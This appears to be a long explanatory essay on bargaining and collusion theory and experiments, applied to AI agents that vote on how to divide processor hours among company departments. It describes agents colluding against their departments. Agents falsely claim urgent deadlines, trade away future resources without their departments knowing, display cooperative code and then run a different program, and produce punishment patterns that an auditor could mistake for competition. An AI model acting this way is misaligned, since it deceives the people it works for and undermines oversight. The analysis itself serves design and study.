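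To see why, suppose that very patient agents would still pass proposals as early as 2 a.m. and as late as 5 a.m. A, B and C all prefer 2 a.m. to 5 a.m., and they form a majority. So 5 a.m. can pass only if at least one of them finds it at least as good as what it expects after a rejection. But 5 a.m. is the worst outcome for that agent that could pass, and if the agent waits, it may get to propose 3 a.m. itself. A very patient agent would rather wait, so 5 a.m. cannot pass after all.

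The hard part of the proof is showing that 3 a.m. would pass once someone proposed it. Cho and Duggan give an example in which C votes first, followed by A, B, D and E. A and B vote against the median because they expect an outcome they prefer to follow. D prefers the median to that outcome, but if D votes for it, E can defeat it and bring about an outcome even worse for D. So D votes against the median too, and it fails.

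This can't happen if C votes first and the order then alternates between agents on either side of the median. To defeat a proposal of the median, agents on both sides would have to like what follows at least as much, and no other hour suits both sides. The theorem assumes that agents don't randomise, that each agent always has some minimum chance of proposing, and that when an agent proposes the median, there is some minimum chance that C votes first.

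In *A folk theorem for the one-dimensional spatial bargaining model*, Cho and Duggan (2015) reach nearly the opposite conclusion for agents who vote simultaneously. If everyone can see the votes afterwards and no agent can impose an outcome alone, patient agents can sustain any policy. If having no policy is bad for everyone, even impatient agents can sustain any outcome, at any positive discount factor.

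The difference comes from how much a single vote can achieve. Suppose everyone expects the others to vote for 5 a.m. and to punish anyone who votes against it. In a simultaneous vote, an agent that votes against 5 a.m. alone cannot stop it and is still punished. Agranov and colleagues' result for five or more members relies on the same effect. When agents vote in turn, the last voters know whether their votes will decide the outcome, and earlier voters can take this into account. The punishment works only if votes are public.

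The median result requires both that agents choose a single setting and that they vote in turn. The members in Baron and Ferejohn's model also vote openly and in turn, yet they can sustain any division if δ is high enough. They can take everything from A and use it to reward C. Agents that set a maintenance time cannot target each other so precisely, because moving it away from A's choice usually moves it away from B's too. A company that wanted to limit bargaining over such a setting could have its agents vote one by one in random order, but this would not protect D and E when the agents divide hours.

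### What unanimity changes

The trio can exclude D and E because it doesn't need their votes. If every division required all five votes, a proposer would have to give hours to all four other agents. With stationary strategies and δ = 0.9, each of the four would get 54 hours and the proposer would keep 84 instead of 192. The division would still be very unequal if delay greatly reduced the value of the hours. At δ = 0.5, the proposer would keep 180 hours and the others would get 30 each.

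Unanimity also undermines the blacklist, because the listed agent would have to vote for its own exclusion. It might do so if it expected the same offer after every refusal, since it would get nothing either way. But it would also lose nothing by refusing, and its refusal would delay the budget for everyone else, so the others would have good reason to offer it a share in return for its vote. Agranov and colleagues limit most of their theoretical results to rules under which a proposer needs at least one other agent's vote but not everyone's.

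The threat of exclusion can no longer support fair arrangements either, but it is less necessary, since A can't take 178 hours without the consent of the agents that would lose them. Requiring four votes out of five would be a compromise that prevents three agents from excluding two but still lets four exclude the fifth.

### Coalitions that last by default

In all these models of dividing a budget, the agents get nothing until a division passes, but many real budgets carry over. In *Dynamic Coalitions*, Baron and Bowen (2013) study a game in which last period's division stays in force unless a majority votes to replace it. In each period, the lottery picks a proposer, and the agents vote between the proposed division and the existing one. The winning division applies for that period and becomes the next default. The discount factor δ now applies from one period to the next.

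With this rule, a trio can last even if the agents know nothing about the past except the current division. Whenever three agents have 100 hours each, every proposer keeps that division. Under any other division, the next proposer forms a new trio with two partners chosen at random.

D can now offer A all 300 hours for one week. D and E would vote for this because they have nothing to lose and would get a chance to join the next trio. A would gain 200 hours at once. After that, it would have the same chance as everyone else of a place in the next trio, so it would average 60 hours a week, 40 fewer than before. A refuses if 40δ/(1 − δ) is more than 200, so the trio lasts if δ is above about 0.83. In Baron and Bowen's example, two of three members split the budget equally, and the threshold is 0.75.

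If A betrays B and C, the whole coalition breaks up, and each of its former members may end up outside the next one. This threat works even if nobody remembers that A betrayed the others. It also deters small bribes. If D offered A 101 hours, A would gain one hour this week and then lose an average of 40 a week.

The coalition depends on how agents break ties. D could propose a new trio of A, D and E with 100 hours each, which would leave A as well off as before. Baron and Bowen assume that an indifferent agent votes for the existing division. They note that if indifferent agents vote for the proposal instead, there is an equilibrium, found by Kalandrakis, in which each proposer takes everything for one period. It could therefore matter a great deal whether a developer instructs an agent to keep the current division when it has no preference.

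Equal shares are harder to sustain in this way. If every agent gets 60 hours each week and can expect an average of 60 after a breakdown, none of them expects to lose anything by accepting a bribe. Baron and Bowen show that when members value the budget in proportion to their share and never waste any of it, no equilibrium of the type they study supports equal shares for everyone. The agents can sustain equal shares by making breakdown worse, for example if a new proposer sometimes gives three agents 60 hours each, gives the other two nothing and leaves 120 hours unused. The trio doesn't need this threat, because its members already risk ending up with nothing if it breaks up. So a default that carries over can make an arrangement that harms two departments easier to sustain than one that treats all five equally.

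A coalition may also keep a wasteful division. If A, B and C took 90 hours each and left 30 unused, all three would prefer 100 each. But if the agents treat any change as the end of the coalition, proposing the better division would put their places in it at risk. By Baron and Bowen's formula, this coalition would last if δ were above about 0.85. Baron and Bowen also show that some coalitions can survive small accidental changes in the division, such as a processor fault might cause.

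These are only some of the possible outcomes. *Existence and Indeterminacy of Markovian Equilibria in Dynamic Bargaining Games* (Anesi and Duggan, 2015) shows that many dynamic bargaining games, including ones in which patient players divide a budget, have a continuum of stationary equilibria. In Baron and Ferejohn's model, assuming that agents ignore history leaves only one symmetric outcome. That assumption is not enough when last week's division is the default, because agents can infer from the default who was in the coalition.

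## Theory: what differences in patience and observability change

The voting models assume that all agents lose the same amount by waiting and that they can see each other's proposals and votes. These assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents that different developers build for different departments. One agent may have a deadline on Tuesday while another runs a year-long project, and each may see only part of what the others do.

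If every agent becomes more patient, cooperation and collusion both usually become easier to sustain. If a single agent is more patient than the others, it can end up with a larger or a smaller share, depending mainly on whether the others need its consent.

### Bargaining when everyone must agree

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) introduced the standard model of two-party bargaining. Suppose A and B take turns proposing how to divide 100 hours until one accepts the other's proposal. If they agree one round later, each hour is worth only δ₁ times as much to A and δ₂ times as much to B.

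Write x for the share that A demands when it proposes, and y for the share that B demands. B can reject A's offer and propose next, which is worth δ₂y to it now. A therefore leaves B exactly that much, so 1 − x = δ₂y. By the same reasoning, 1 − y = δ₁x. Solving the two equations gives

x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

If both agents have a δ of 0.95 and A proposes first, A gets about 51 hours. If A's δ is 0.99 instead, it gets about 84. By waiting one round, B loses 5% of whatever it expects to get and A loses only 1%, so A can hold out for more. The order of proposals matters much less, since A still gets 83 hours if B goes first. Making both agents more patient barely helps B if its percentage loss from delay is still five times A's. With a δ of 0.999 for A and 0.995 for B, A still gets about 83 hours.

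Patience is also an advantage when the same two parties bargain repeatedly. *Patience in repeated bargaining* proves this and corrects an error about it in Muthoo's 1999 textbook.

The advantage can be just as striking in larger groups if every member has a veto. *Proposal power and majority rule in multilateral bargaining with costly recognition* (Yildirim, 2007) shows that under unanimity, agents with equal costs of competing to propose have expected payoffs inversely proportional to 1 − δ. The same proportions hold if a fair lottery picks the proposer at no cost to the agents. With three agents whose δs are 0.99, 0.95 and 0.95, the patient agent can expect about 71% of the budget and the other two about 14% each.

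### Bargaining when a majority is enough

Under majority rule, the others can leave the patient agent out. Kawamori (2005), in *Players' Patience and Equilibrium Payoffs in the Baron-Ferejohn Model*, finds that a more patient member then gets less. Each member's expected share is inversely proportional to its δ:

share of agent i = (1/δᵢ) ÷ (the sum of 1/δ over all agents).

For the same three agents, the results are very different from those under unanimity:

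| Agent | δ | Expected share if all three must agree | Expected share if two votes are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 71.4% | 32.4% |
| B | 0.95 | 14.3% | 33.8% |
| C | 0.95 | 14.3% | 33.8% |

To see where these numbers come from, suppose that the agents are dividing 100 hours and A requires more hours for its vote than B or C does. B and C would then always seek each other's votes, and A would get hours only when the lottery picked it as proposer. A could then expect fewer hours after a failed vote, so it would accept fewer hours for its vote. In equilibrium, all three agents require the same number of hours, which here is 32.1.

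The fewest hours an agent will accept for its vote is its δ times the hours it expects from another round. That minimum is 32.1 hours for all three agents, so A must expect 32.1/0.99, or 32.4 hours, while B and C must each expect 32.1/0.95, or 33.8. If each agent has a one in three chance of proposing, A receives 32.1 hours for its vote in about 30.5% of rounds, and B and C each do in about 34.8%.

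Kawamori's result holds if the agents are sufficiently patient, have similar chances of proposing and don't need unanimity. Within those limits, neither the exact chances nor the exact majority required affects the expected shares. If A becomes slightly more likely to propose, the others offer it a share for its vote slightly less often, and the two effects cancel. *Asymmetric Legislative Bargaining* (Copic, 2017) likewise finds that, under minor restrictions, every agent who is offered a share for its vote gets the same amount.

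When the agents differ more in patience, the smallest shares they will accept for their votes no longer equalise. In a three-agent example from Yildirim, the most patient agent never gets an offer. If the δs are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and the lottery is fair, the expected shares are about 30%, 38% and 32%. The most patient agent does worst, but the least patient one doesn't do best, because it accepts less than 10 hours out of 100 for its vote. If its δ falls to 0.1, it accepts less than 3 hours and its expected share drops to 27%. So a department gains nothing by making its agent very impatient.

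It was unexpected that patience could hurt. Hulya Eraslan had earlier concluded that patient agents can't be worse off under general voting rules. She pointed out the error in that conclusion herself, and Yildirim thanks her for it.

Yildirim mainly studies agents that can spend effort to become the proposer, as departments do when they lobby for their own budget plans. A patient agent has more reason to do this, because it rarely gets hours any other way. With δs of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, competition for the right to propose lets the most patient agent overtake the least patient one, even after subtracting the effort it spends. But all of that effort is wasted from the company's point of view.

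### Hiding patience, and being threatened because of it

These results give agents a reason to misrepresent their patience, in a direction that depends on the voting rule. An agent with a veto would like to seem patient so that the others offer it more, while an agent under majority rule would rather seem impatient. *Coalition Formation and Asymmetric Information in a Legislative Bargaining Game* studies members who don't know each other's patience, and finds that the others want to exclude a member that reveals itself as patient. This makes it harder for members' behavior to reveal how patient they are. If it does, then under a standard restriction on what members may infer from unexpected moves, the patient member buys more votes than it needs. An AI agent may therefore claim to have an urgent deadline because the voting rule rewards seeming impatient, whether or not the deadline is real.

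Patience can also make an agent easier to threaten. The prospect of five Mondays without hours matters much more to a patient agent than to an impatient one, so the others can demand more from it in return for not carrying out the threat. *Evolution of Impatience* argues that impatient players can therefore have an evolutionary advantage in games with threats of punishment. In its example, evolution favours impatience in one population and patience in the other, although the reverse would be more efficient.

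An operator choosing an agent's δ therefore has to consider what the agent will be doing. The same patience that gets it 84 hours from a single counterpart may keep it out of a majority or expose it to extortion.

### Trading the present for the future

Agents that differ in patience can also make deals that equally patient agents cannot. *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences* (Lehrer and Pauzner, 1999) shows that two players can both gain if the less patient player takes more early on and the more patient player takes more later.

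The weekly processor slot is worth 10 to an agent that uses it alone and 2 to each agent if both claim it. A has a δ of 0.99 and B has a δ of 0.95. If they alternate, each does about as well as it would with a steady 5 a week. If B instead gets the slot for the first 20 weeks and A gets it for good after that, the arrangement is worth a steady 6.4 a week to B and 8.2 to A. Both gain, even though the processor does no more work, because the weeks after week 20 make up 82% of the value of the future for A and only 36% for B.

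The plan fails in week 21. By then B has had everything it was promised and can expect nothing more, so it may as well claim the slot and get 2 a week from the resulting collisions. A can foresee this and has no reason to wait for 20 weeks. Making both agents more patient wouldn't help, because B would still have nothing to lose. Lehrer and Pauzner find that many trades of this kind can't last, however patient the players are, even if the whole plan gives each player more than it could secure alone. Houba and Wen (2006) explain in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model with Different Time Preferences* that, at every point, the rest of the plan must also give each player at least what it could secure alone.

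The agents can keep part of the trade by giving B one week in four after week 20. Even just after its turn, B's future is then worth as much as a steady 2.3 a week, slightly more than the 2 it could get by breaking the arrangement. The whole plan is worth 7.2 a week to B and 6.2 to A. Both still do better than by alternating, but A gives up a good part of its gain because B can't bind itself. With an enforceable contract, A could keep every slot from week 21 onwards.

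Such trades may suit the agents better than the departments they work for. If B's instructions mention only this quarter's targets, B will trade away next year's slots for little in return, and its department may not find out until next year.

Even agents with the same δ can trade in this way if their operators plan to replace them at different times. In *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games*, Kim and Morooka (2024) analyse players who serve overlapping terms of fixed length. An agent near the end of its term gives no weight to what happens after it leaves, but a recent arrival cares about that period because it will still be serving. The range of payoffs they can reach by trading shrinks as their shared δ rises, because each agent then cares more equally about every week of its term and gains less by moving payoffs between weeks. These are payoffs the players could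 achieve together, but each player may not have reason to comply with the arrangement that produces them.

Delay can be part of a trade. Houba and Wen study two parties that negotiate a permanent contract while an interim arrangement continues. Suppose A and B each use half the processor for 20 weeks, then sign a contract that gives B 20%. For B, this is worth the same as an immediate contract for 39%. For A, it is worth a steady 75%, compared with 61% under that immediate contract. B would agree to this only if it expected refusal to lead to something worse than the interim arrangement, such as a strike in Houba and Wen's labour disputes. To an outsider, the 20 weeks could look like failed bargaining, even though the delay leaves A better off and B no worse off than the immediate contract would.

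### Punishments that bad luck sets off

The threats so far have depended on agents knowing who deviated. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that can see the market price but not how much each rival produces. A low price could mean that a rival has cheated or that customers are buying less. The firms restrict output until the price falls below a certain level, then compete for a fixed number of periods, and then restrict output again.

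The same can happen when A and B share a processor and see only whether it ran slowly that week. The earlier payoffs are now averages, so joint restraint gives each agent 3 on average, a lone deviator gets 5, and mutual overloading gives each 1. The processor runs slowly in 60% of weeks when one agent overloads it, but faults also slow it in 10% of weeks when neither does. After every slow week that follows joint restraint, both agents overload the processor for k weeks.

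With δ = 0.9, four weeks of punishment deter deviation, but three are slightly too few. Since neither agent deviates, only faults trigger punishment. The agents still spend about two weeks in seven punishing each other, which reduces the value of the arrangement from 3 a week to about 2.5. Both may be certain that a fault caused the latest slow week, but if they ignored slow weeks, each could overload the processor without being punished.

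More accurate information makes the arrangement more valuable. If faults slow the processor in only 5% of weeks, three weeks of punishment are enough and the arrangement is worth about 2.8. If faults slow it in 30% of weeks, no punishment of this kind works at any δ, because a deviator only doubles the risk of punishment it already faces.

Successful collusion leaves no punishments in the record when observation is perfect, but when observation is imperfect it produces regular outbreaks of conflict. An auditor could easily mistake these for proof of competition and clear the agents of collusion.

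### Why speed is not the same as patience

An agent's δ depends both on how much it cares about the future and on how long it must wait for the next round. If r is the rate at which it discounts the future and Δ is the length of a round, then

δ = exp(−rΔ).

Halving r has the same effect on δ as halving Δ. For agents that see everything, the two changes also have the same effect on cooperation. This seems to imply that AI agents, which can meet every minute, will find it very easy to collude.

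Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) show in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* that when agents see only noisy signs of each other's conduct, a lower discount rate r always improves the prospects for cooperation. But when r is already small, shorter rounds always worsen those prospects, and so does reporting the accumulated information sooner.

Shorter rounds contain less information. Suppose an agent that overloads the processor reduces the processor's output by an average of 10 jobs a day, while random variation in daily output has a standard deviation of 20 jobs. Over 25 days, the agent reduces output by 250 jobs, against a random variation of 100, so the loss is noticeable. Over one hour, it reduces output by 0.4 jobs, against a random variation of about 4. Suppose also that the agents look only at output since the last check, and set their threshold so that they wrongly start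 a punishment about once every 100 days.

| How often the agents check | Chance of punishing a persistent deviator within 25 days | Chance of punishing without a deviation within 25 days |
|---|---|---|
| Every 25 days | 97% | 25% |
| Every day | 58% | 22% |
| Every hour | 30% | 22% |

With hourly checks, a deviator is only slightly more likely to be punished than an agent that keeps to the arrangement.

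The agents could keep a running total of output and judge it every 25 days. But if output has been unusually high by day 20, an agent that can see the total can overload the processor for the last five days with little risk. Slower reporting can help the agents cooperate, because an agent that sees no figures until day 25 can't time its deviations this way.

*Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) studies a limiting case of this, in which two firms sell the same product, choose how much to produce and see a price that fluctuates continuously. If the firms can respond to new information quickly enough, they can't sustain any collusion, even if they can pay each other or treat each other unequally.

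The form of the information also matters. Suppose overloading sometimes crashes the processor, and crashes are otherwise rare. A crash is equally strong evidence of overloading whether the agents check every week or every minute, so shorter rounds do much less harm to collusion. Fast agents could therefore collude more easily where deviations cause conspicuous accidents than where they only cause slight slowdowns. If the platform publishes every action with the name of the agent that took it, agents don't have to infer who did what, and shorter rounds again have the same effect as greater patience.

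### When each agent sees something different

In Green and Porter's model, every firm sees the same price, so they all know when a punishment begins. But agents with private signals can disagree about whether anyone has cheated.

Suppose A and B each see only how fast their own jobs ran, and faults slow each agent's jobs in 10% of weeks, independently of the other's. When A has a slow week, the chance that a fault also slowed B's jobs is only 10%. If B was keeping to the arrangement, it most likely noticed nothing and expects restraint to continue. If A overloads the processor to punish B, B will probably see this as an unprovoked deviation and retaliate.

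A therefore has good reason not to punish B. If it trusts B to keep to the arrangement, it should attribute its slow week to a fault and keep limiting its own use of the processor. But if A always reasons this way, B can overload the processor without consequences, and A's trust is misplaced. To sustain cooperation, A has to be willing to punish B even though it believes B is innocent and knows B may not understand why.

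If the agents regularly message each other about what they saw, they have a common record on which to base a punishment. The reports must be honest, though, and A may accuse B falsely if punishing B gives A more hours. A group of three or more can weaken this incentive by giving the accused agent's hours to agents other than the accuser. Collusion that relies on messages also gives an auditor something to read, which tacit collusion does not.

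### When colluders do better knowing less

More accurate information helped A and B when faults slowed their processor, which fits the common view that colluders benefit from seeing as much of each other's conduct as possible. But faster reporting could hurt them. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, give another reason to doubt the common view. They note that several real cartels worked to hide their members' individual actions and results from one another, and show that such privacy can raise a cartel's profits.

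Firms in a cartel often divide the market into territories, one for each firm. Information about a rival's territory can help a firm check whether the rival is keeping its promises, but it can also show the firm when invading that territory would be most profitable.

Suppose two AI agents, A and B, each have their own processor and agree not to run jobs on the other's. In three weeks out of four, B's processor is busy and A would gain only 10 by intruding. In the fourth, it is nearly idle and A would gain 50. B notices any intrusion afterwards, and its response costs A the equivalent of 30. If A can see how busy B's processor is, it waits for an idle week and intrudes. If A can't, it expects to gain 20 from intruding, which is less than the 30 it would lose, so it stays away. Here, hiding the information sustains the agreement without making either agent more patient or the punishment harsher.

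More observability can therefore help or hurt colluders. Information about who deviated usually makes punishment more effective, at least if it doesn't arrive too continuously, but information about current opportunities can make deviation more tempting. Idowu and colleagues' argument that collusion needs strong monitoring inside the group applies mainly to information about past conduct.

The same distinction matters for the company that runs the Monday meeting. Publishing votes helps B and C discipline A, but publishing each department's current backlog could show D the weeks when A most needs hours and a bribe is therefore most likely to work.

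### Agents that can read each other's code

An AI agent might be able to read the code that determines what a counterpart will do next, instead of having to infer what it did in the past. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies a game played once in which each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the text of the others before it acts.

For the shared processor, A and B could both submit a program that compares the text of the two programs, holds back if they are identical and otherwise overloads the processor. Both programs then hold back, and each agent gets 3. If A submits any other program, B's program overloads the processor and A gets at most 1. Neither agent can gain by changing only its own program. This works at any δ, even zero, because the punishment arrives in the same round as the deviation. Tennenholtz shows that programs can support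 roughly the same outcomes in a single game as the folk theorem allows patient players in a repeated one.

That range includes harmful outcomes. If A's program rejects every offer from D, D can't break up the trio by offering 298 hours, however little A's department cares about next week.

Comparing texts is fragile, since one extra space in A's program would make B's program overload the processor. Programs that try to prove how the other will act, like the one DiGiovanni describes, don't need identical texts, but they do need code simple enough to reason about. An agent that could inspect every number inside a language model would still have great difficulty predicting the model's vote, and it would also need to see the model's instructions.

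Whatever form the programs take, the result depends on each department being committed to run the program that the other side reads. If A's department can replace its program after B has read it, A can display the cooperative text so that B's program holds back, then run another program that overloads the processor and collect 5. Something outside the agents has to prevent this, such as a platform that locks both programs before either can read the other. Without such a lock, reading code is just another form of observability. B may discover the replacement before the following week and respond then, but this deters A only if A gives enough weight to that week, which in this game again requires a δ of at least 0.5.

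## Experiments with human bargainers

Theory leaves open whether people who are patient enough to sustain an arrangement will adopt it. Experimenters can test this. Because they can't make participants more patient, they usually end the game at random, with a 90% chance of another round representing a discount factor (δ) of 0.9.

The chance of another round is an imperfect substitute for patience. Participants usually collect their money at the end of a session of an hour or two, so nobody has to wait long for it. The experiments therefore show how people behave when they expect to meet again, but reveal little about how behavior depends on how much someone cares about next year. Everyone in a group also faces the same chance of another round, so such experiments can't test the predictions about agents that differ in patience.

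### How far cooperation follows the chance of meeting again

Early experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma found that a higher chance of another round had only a weak effect on cooperation. When Roth and Murnighan raised that chance from 10.5% to 89.5% in 1978, first-round cooperation rose from 19% to 36%. Their participants played only one repeated game under each condition, against a preprogrammed opponent.

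Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, combined data from 15 later papers, with 2,415 participants who each had the chance to play at least seven games. They estimated how many people would cooperate in the first round with the payoffs that Roth and Murnighan used:

| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
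|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that newcomers barely respond to the chance of another round, but experienced players respond strongly. They also found that cooperation falls to low levels with experience when no equilibrium supports it. People seem to respond to whether the game has a fixed end, as well as to its length. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared games that ended at random with games of fixed length and found that the prospect of further rounds made people less opportunistic.

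The critical discount factor for the payoffs in the table is one third. In theory, a 50% chance of another round is therefore enough to sustain cooperation, but only half of experienced players cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation becomes common only when it is a good choice even for someone who is quite unsure what the other player will do. People also cooperate less when they would lose more by cooperating while the other player defects, although this loss doesn't appear in the formula for the critical discount factor.

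### Dividing a single budget

*The Determinants of Multilateral Bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2020) collects the data from all experiments through 2018 on Baron and Ferejohn's game under majority rule, and analyses the comparable ones together. As in the original model, each group divides a single budget, and δ is the share of the budget left after a failed vote.

Some of the results match the stationary prediction. About 62% of proposals gave a share only to a minimum winning coalition, and groups passed 85% of proposals in the first round. But proposers asked for much less than the theory predicts, as these averages from participants' sixth to tenth games show:

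| Group size | δ | Could members talk? | Proposer's share | Stationary prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | No | 50% | 83% |
| 3 | 1 | No | 52% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | Yes | 61% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.8 | No | 42% | 68% |
| 5 | 0.8 | Yes | 56% | 68% |
| 7 | 0.5 | No | 26% | 79% |

In groups of three, proposers asked for about half the budget whether a failed vote destroyed half of it or none. Voters, however, rejected more proposals when a failed vote destroyed less. In the published version of the paper, Baranski and Morton (2021) report that after about a dozen games, proposers do get a smaller share when a failed vote destroys less of the budget, though the evidence is weak.

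Proposers got a smaller share in larger groups, and the share fell much more steeply with group size than the theory predicts. Groups of seven also took longer to agree than groups of three or five, but this result comes from a single experiment in which only 28 people played in groups of seven.

Communication raised proposers' shares, made minimum winning coalitions more common and reduced the chance of delay by about nine percentage points. In one of the experiments, voters used their messages to press for excluding other voters, which helps explain why proposers could give their partners less.

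After a proposal failed, the members who had rejected their share often retaliated against its proposer when they got the chance. Baranski and Morton also found moderate evidence that these members punished those who had voted for the failed proposal. So people respond to history even when the group will divide only one budget. Proposers who expect retaliation have a reason to ask for less, which may partly explain why they demand less than predicted.

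### Dividing one budget after another

Agranov and colleagues ran the closest human equivalent of the Monday meeting. They recruited 105 students at New York University and put them in groups of three. Each group divided 200 tokens, worth $20, by majority vote, and each failed vote cut the budget by a fifth. After each division, the group had a 70% chance of getting another budget. Participants played eight of these games and changed groups between games. Before each proposal, they could send messages to the whole group or to one member privately.

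In one version of the experiment, a lottery chose the proposer for every new budget. In the other, the group voted after each division on whether to keep the current proposer, and held a lottery only if the proposer lost. The stationary prediction for both versions is that the proposer keeps 147 tokens and gives one partner 53.

Each group divided four budgets before the experimenters revealed whether the game had already ended. This produced longer records than a 70% chance of continuing would otherwise provide. The main results come from these four budgets in each participant's last four games.

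Where the rules allowed it, the same participant was the proposer for all four budgets in 91.7% of cases. The first proposer earned an average of 355 tokens under these rules, compared with 265 under the lottery. The lottery figure is almost exactly a third of the four budgets combined.

The groups also divided the tokens in very different ways:

| Division | Proposer could keep the role | Lottery for every budget |
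|---|---|---|
| Equal, between two members | 31% | about 23% |
| Equal, among all three | 27% | about 60% |
| Unequal, between two members | 26% | about 5% |
| Unequal, among all three | 16% | about 12% |

The approximate figures for the lottery combine Agranov and colleagues' separate percentages for coalition size and equality. The lottery groups included all three members more often, but the evidence for this difference is marginal (p = 0.088).

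Groups of similar students playing under identical rules therefore settled on different arrangements, as the folk theorem allows. Agranov and colleagues tried adding risk aversion, concern for fairness and differences in strategy to the stationary model, but none explained the full pattern. They conclude that no single equilibrium would predict most of what the groups did.

Once a group had settled on a type of coalition, it rarely changed. Where proposers could keep the role, 94% of two-member coalitions were followed by another two-member coalition for the next budget. When the proposer stayed the same, they kept the same partner about 90% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random. The third member usually got nothing from one budget to the next, much as the trio excludes D and E.

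Pairs often held together even when the lottery changed the proposer. When the lottery picked the previous proposer's partner, and that person formed a pair, the pair included the previous proposer 82% of the time. When it picked the excluded member, that person usually formed a pair too, and left out the previous proposer in 83% of cases. With stationary strategies, both figures would be about 50%.

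Much of this was explicit collusion. Where proposers could keep the role, 97% of groups discussed the game before making proposals. One participant wrote, "ok wanna 100/100 every time?" A two-member coalition was more likely when the proposer received a private message promoting the sender's own interests, by 48 percentage points in this version and 68 under the lottery. It was less likely when there were public calls for fairness, by 23 and 11 points respectively. Participants chose their own messages, though, so some of these differences may reflect what they already intended to do. Both versions allowed messages, so the experiment doesn't show whether the pairs would have formed without them.

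Equal division was more common than in experiments with a single budget, where proposers usually take more than their partners. Agranov and colleagues suggest that people find equal shares easier to agree on, and that excluding anyone who departs from them is a punishment people can easily understand.

People may also divide equally because they can't work out who is in a weak position. Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, studied groups of three that had one to three rounds to agree. Suppose A proposes first, B second and C third. In theory A can take everything, although C seems strong because it makes the last proposal. In the second round, B would have to offer C more than A for a vote, because C can wait for its own turn to propose. B would therefore make a deal with A and leave C with nothing, so C gains nothing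 by rejecting A's first proposal.

Few people reason this far. In one-round games, students at the California Institute of Technology who bought a single vote kept 77% of the budget on average, and only 9% of these proposals were equal splits. In three-round games, those who bought the weaker member's vote kept just over half, and 62% of their proposals were equal splits. Voters also began to care about fairness in the longer games, so proposing equal shares was close to the best choice. Students at another university, whose average mathematics scores were lower, began to divide equally in games with only two rounds. Equal sharing among people is therefore weak evidence that agents with more analytical skill would share equally.

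### When anyone can make an offer at any time

A proposer who keeps the role also controls which divisions reach a vote, so the excluded member can't offer a bribe. Tremewan and Vanberg (2015), in *The dynamics of coalition formation*, removed this advantage. Groups of three saw a set of possible divisions, and each member could select one at any time. For each second that at least two members had the same division selected, the group earned 12 points, divided in that way. The game ended after a total of 30 seconds of agreement, so disagreement didn't reduce the group's earnings. The 72 participants played 20 games with changing partners and couldn't talk.

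In the last ten games, two members shared all the points for about two-thirds of the time. But an equal split between two members lasted 2.0 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 seconds for an equal split among all three.

The excluded member could break up a pair by bribing one of its members, just as D could bribe A to leave the trio. When a group abandoned an equal division between two members, 58% of the time it moved to a new pair that included the excluded member. In about half of these cases, the person who switched partners got more than half the points.

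Most participants took the better deal whenever they could. In the last ten games, 87% of their offers and 78% of their acceptances gave them at least as many points per second as the previous division. Given how other participants behaved, this was also nearly always the best choice for the rest of the game. In the first ten games, people were less likely to abandon a partner who had passed up tempting offers, but they stopped rewarding this loyalty as they gained experience.

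Baron and Bowen's model of budgets that carry over suggests that coalitions should be easier to sustain than equal shares for everyone, but in this experiment equal shares lasted longest. However, their model has no known last period, while these participants knew how many points were left. Group members' personalities may also have mattered, since people who scored higher on agreeableness chose the equal three-way division more often.

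These pairs were short-lived, unlike those in Agranov and colleagues' experiment. This was probably in part because the excluded member was free to make offers, but the participants also couldn't exchange promises and knew when the game would end. Neither experiment varied these conditions separately.

### Colluding without talking

In *Collusion and equilibrium selection in auctions*, Kwasnica and Sherstyuk tested whether people can collude when they communicate only through their bids. Two or five bidders competed for two items, A and B, whose prices rose at the same time until bidding stopped. Bidders knew only their own values for the items, which were between 1 and 100. The same people bid against each other in up to 25 auctions and didn't know which would be the last.

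Suppose the first bidder values item A at 38 and item B at 8, while the second values them at 36 and 29. If both bid up to their values, the first buys A for 36 and the second buys B for 8, so their profits are 2 and 21. They can do better if they divide the items early. Both start by bidding on A. When its price reaches 8, the second bidder can bid 9 and hope for a profit of 27, or switch to B, pay 1 and make 28. The second bidder switches, and the first leaves B alone. Their profits rise to 30 and 28, at the seller's expense. If either breaks this arrangement, the other can return to competitive bidding.

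Kwasnica and Sherstyuk called a market collusive if its average price was less than half the competitive level. When the items had separate values, as in this example, 3 of 30 two-bidder markets were collusive when the bidders were new, compared with 7 of 12 when the bidders had already taken part in another two-bidder session. Experienced bidders had therefore often learned to collude without talking to each other.

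In some markets, bidders who bought both items received a bonus on top of the items' separate values. They could then gain by taking turns to buy both at the lowest price, and some did. Five of 16 markets among newcomers were collusive when the bonus was 50. A bonus of 101 made taking turns even more profitable, but none of 16 markets among newcomers and only 2 of 11 among experienced bidders were collusive.

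Bidders in real auctions have also sent signals through their bids. In 1997, the US Federal Communications Commission fined the company Mercury PCS $650,000 for ending its bids for radio frequencies with digits that revealed its strategy.

None of the five-bidder markets was collusive. This may be partly because signalling helps larger groups less, since they must compete until only two bidders remain on the items. But in the 13 auctions where signalling could still have lowered the price, the price stayed at or above the competitive level. The five bidders also never took turns winning at the lowest price, although this could have earned them more than competing.

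## Pricing algorithms in simulations and in real markets

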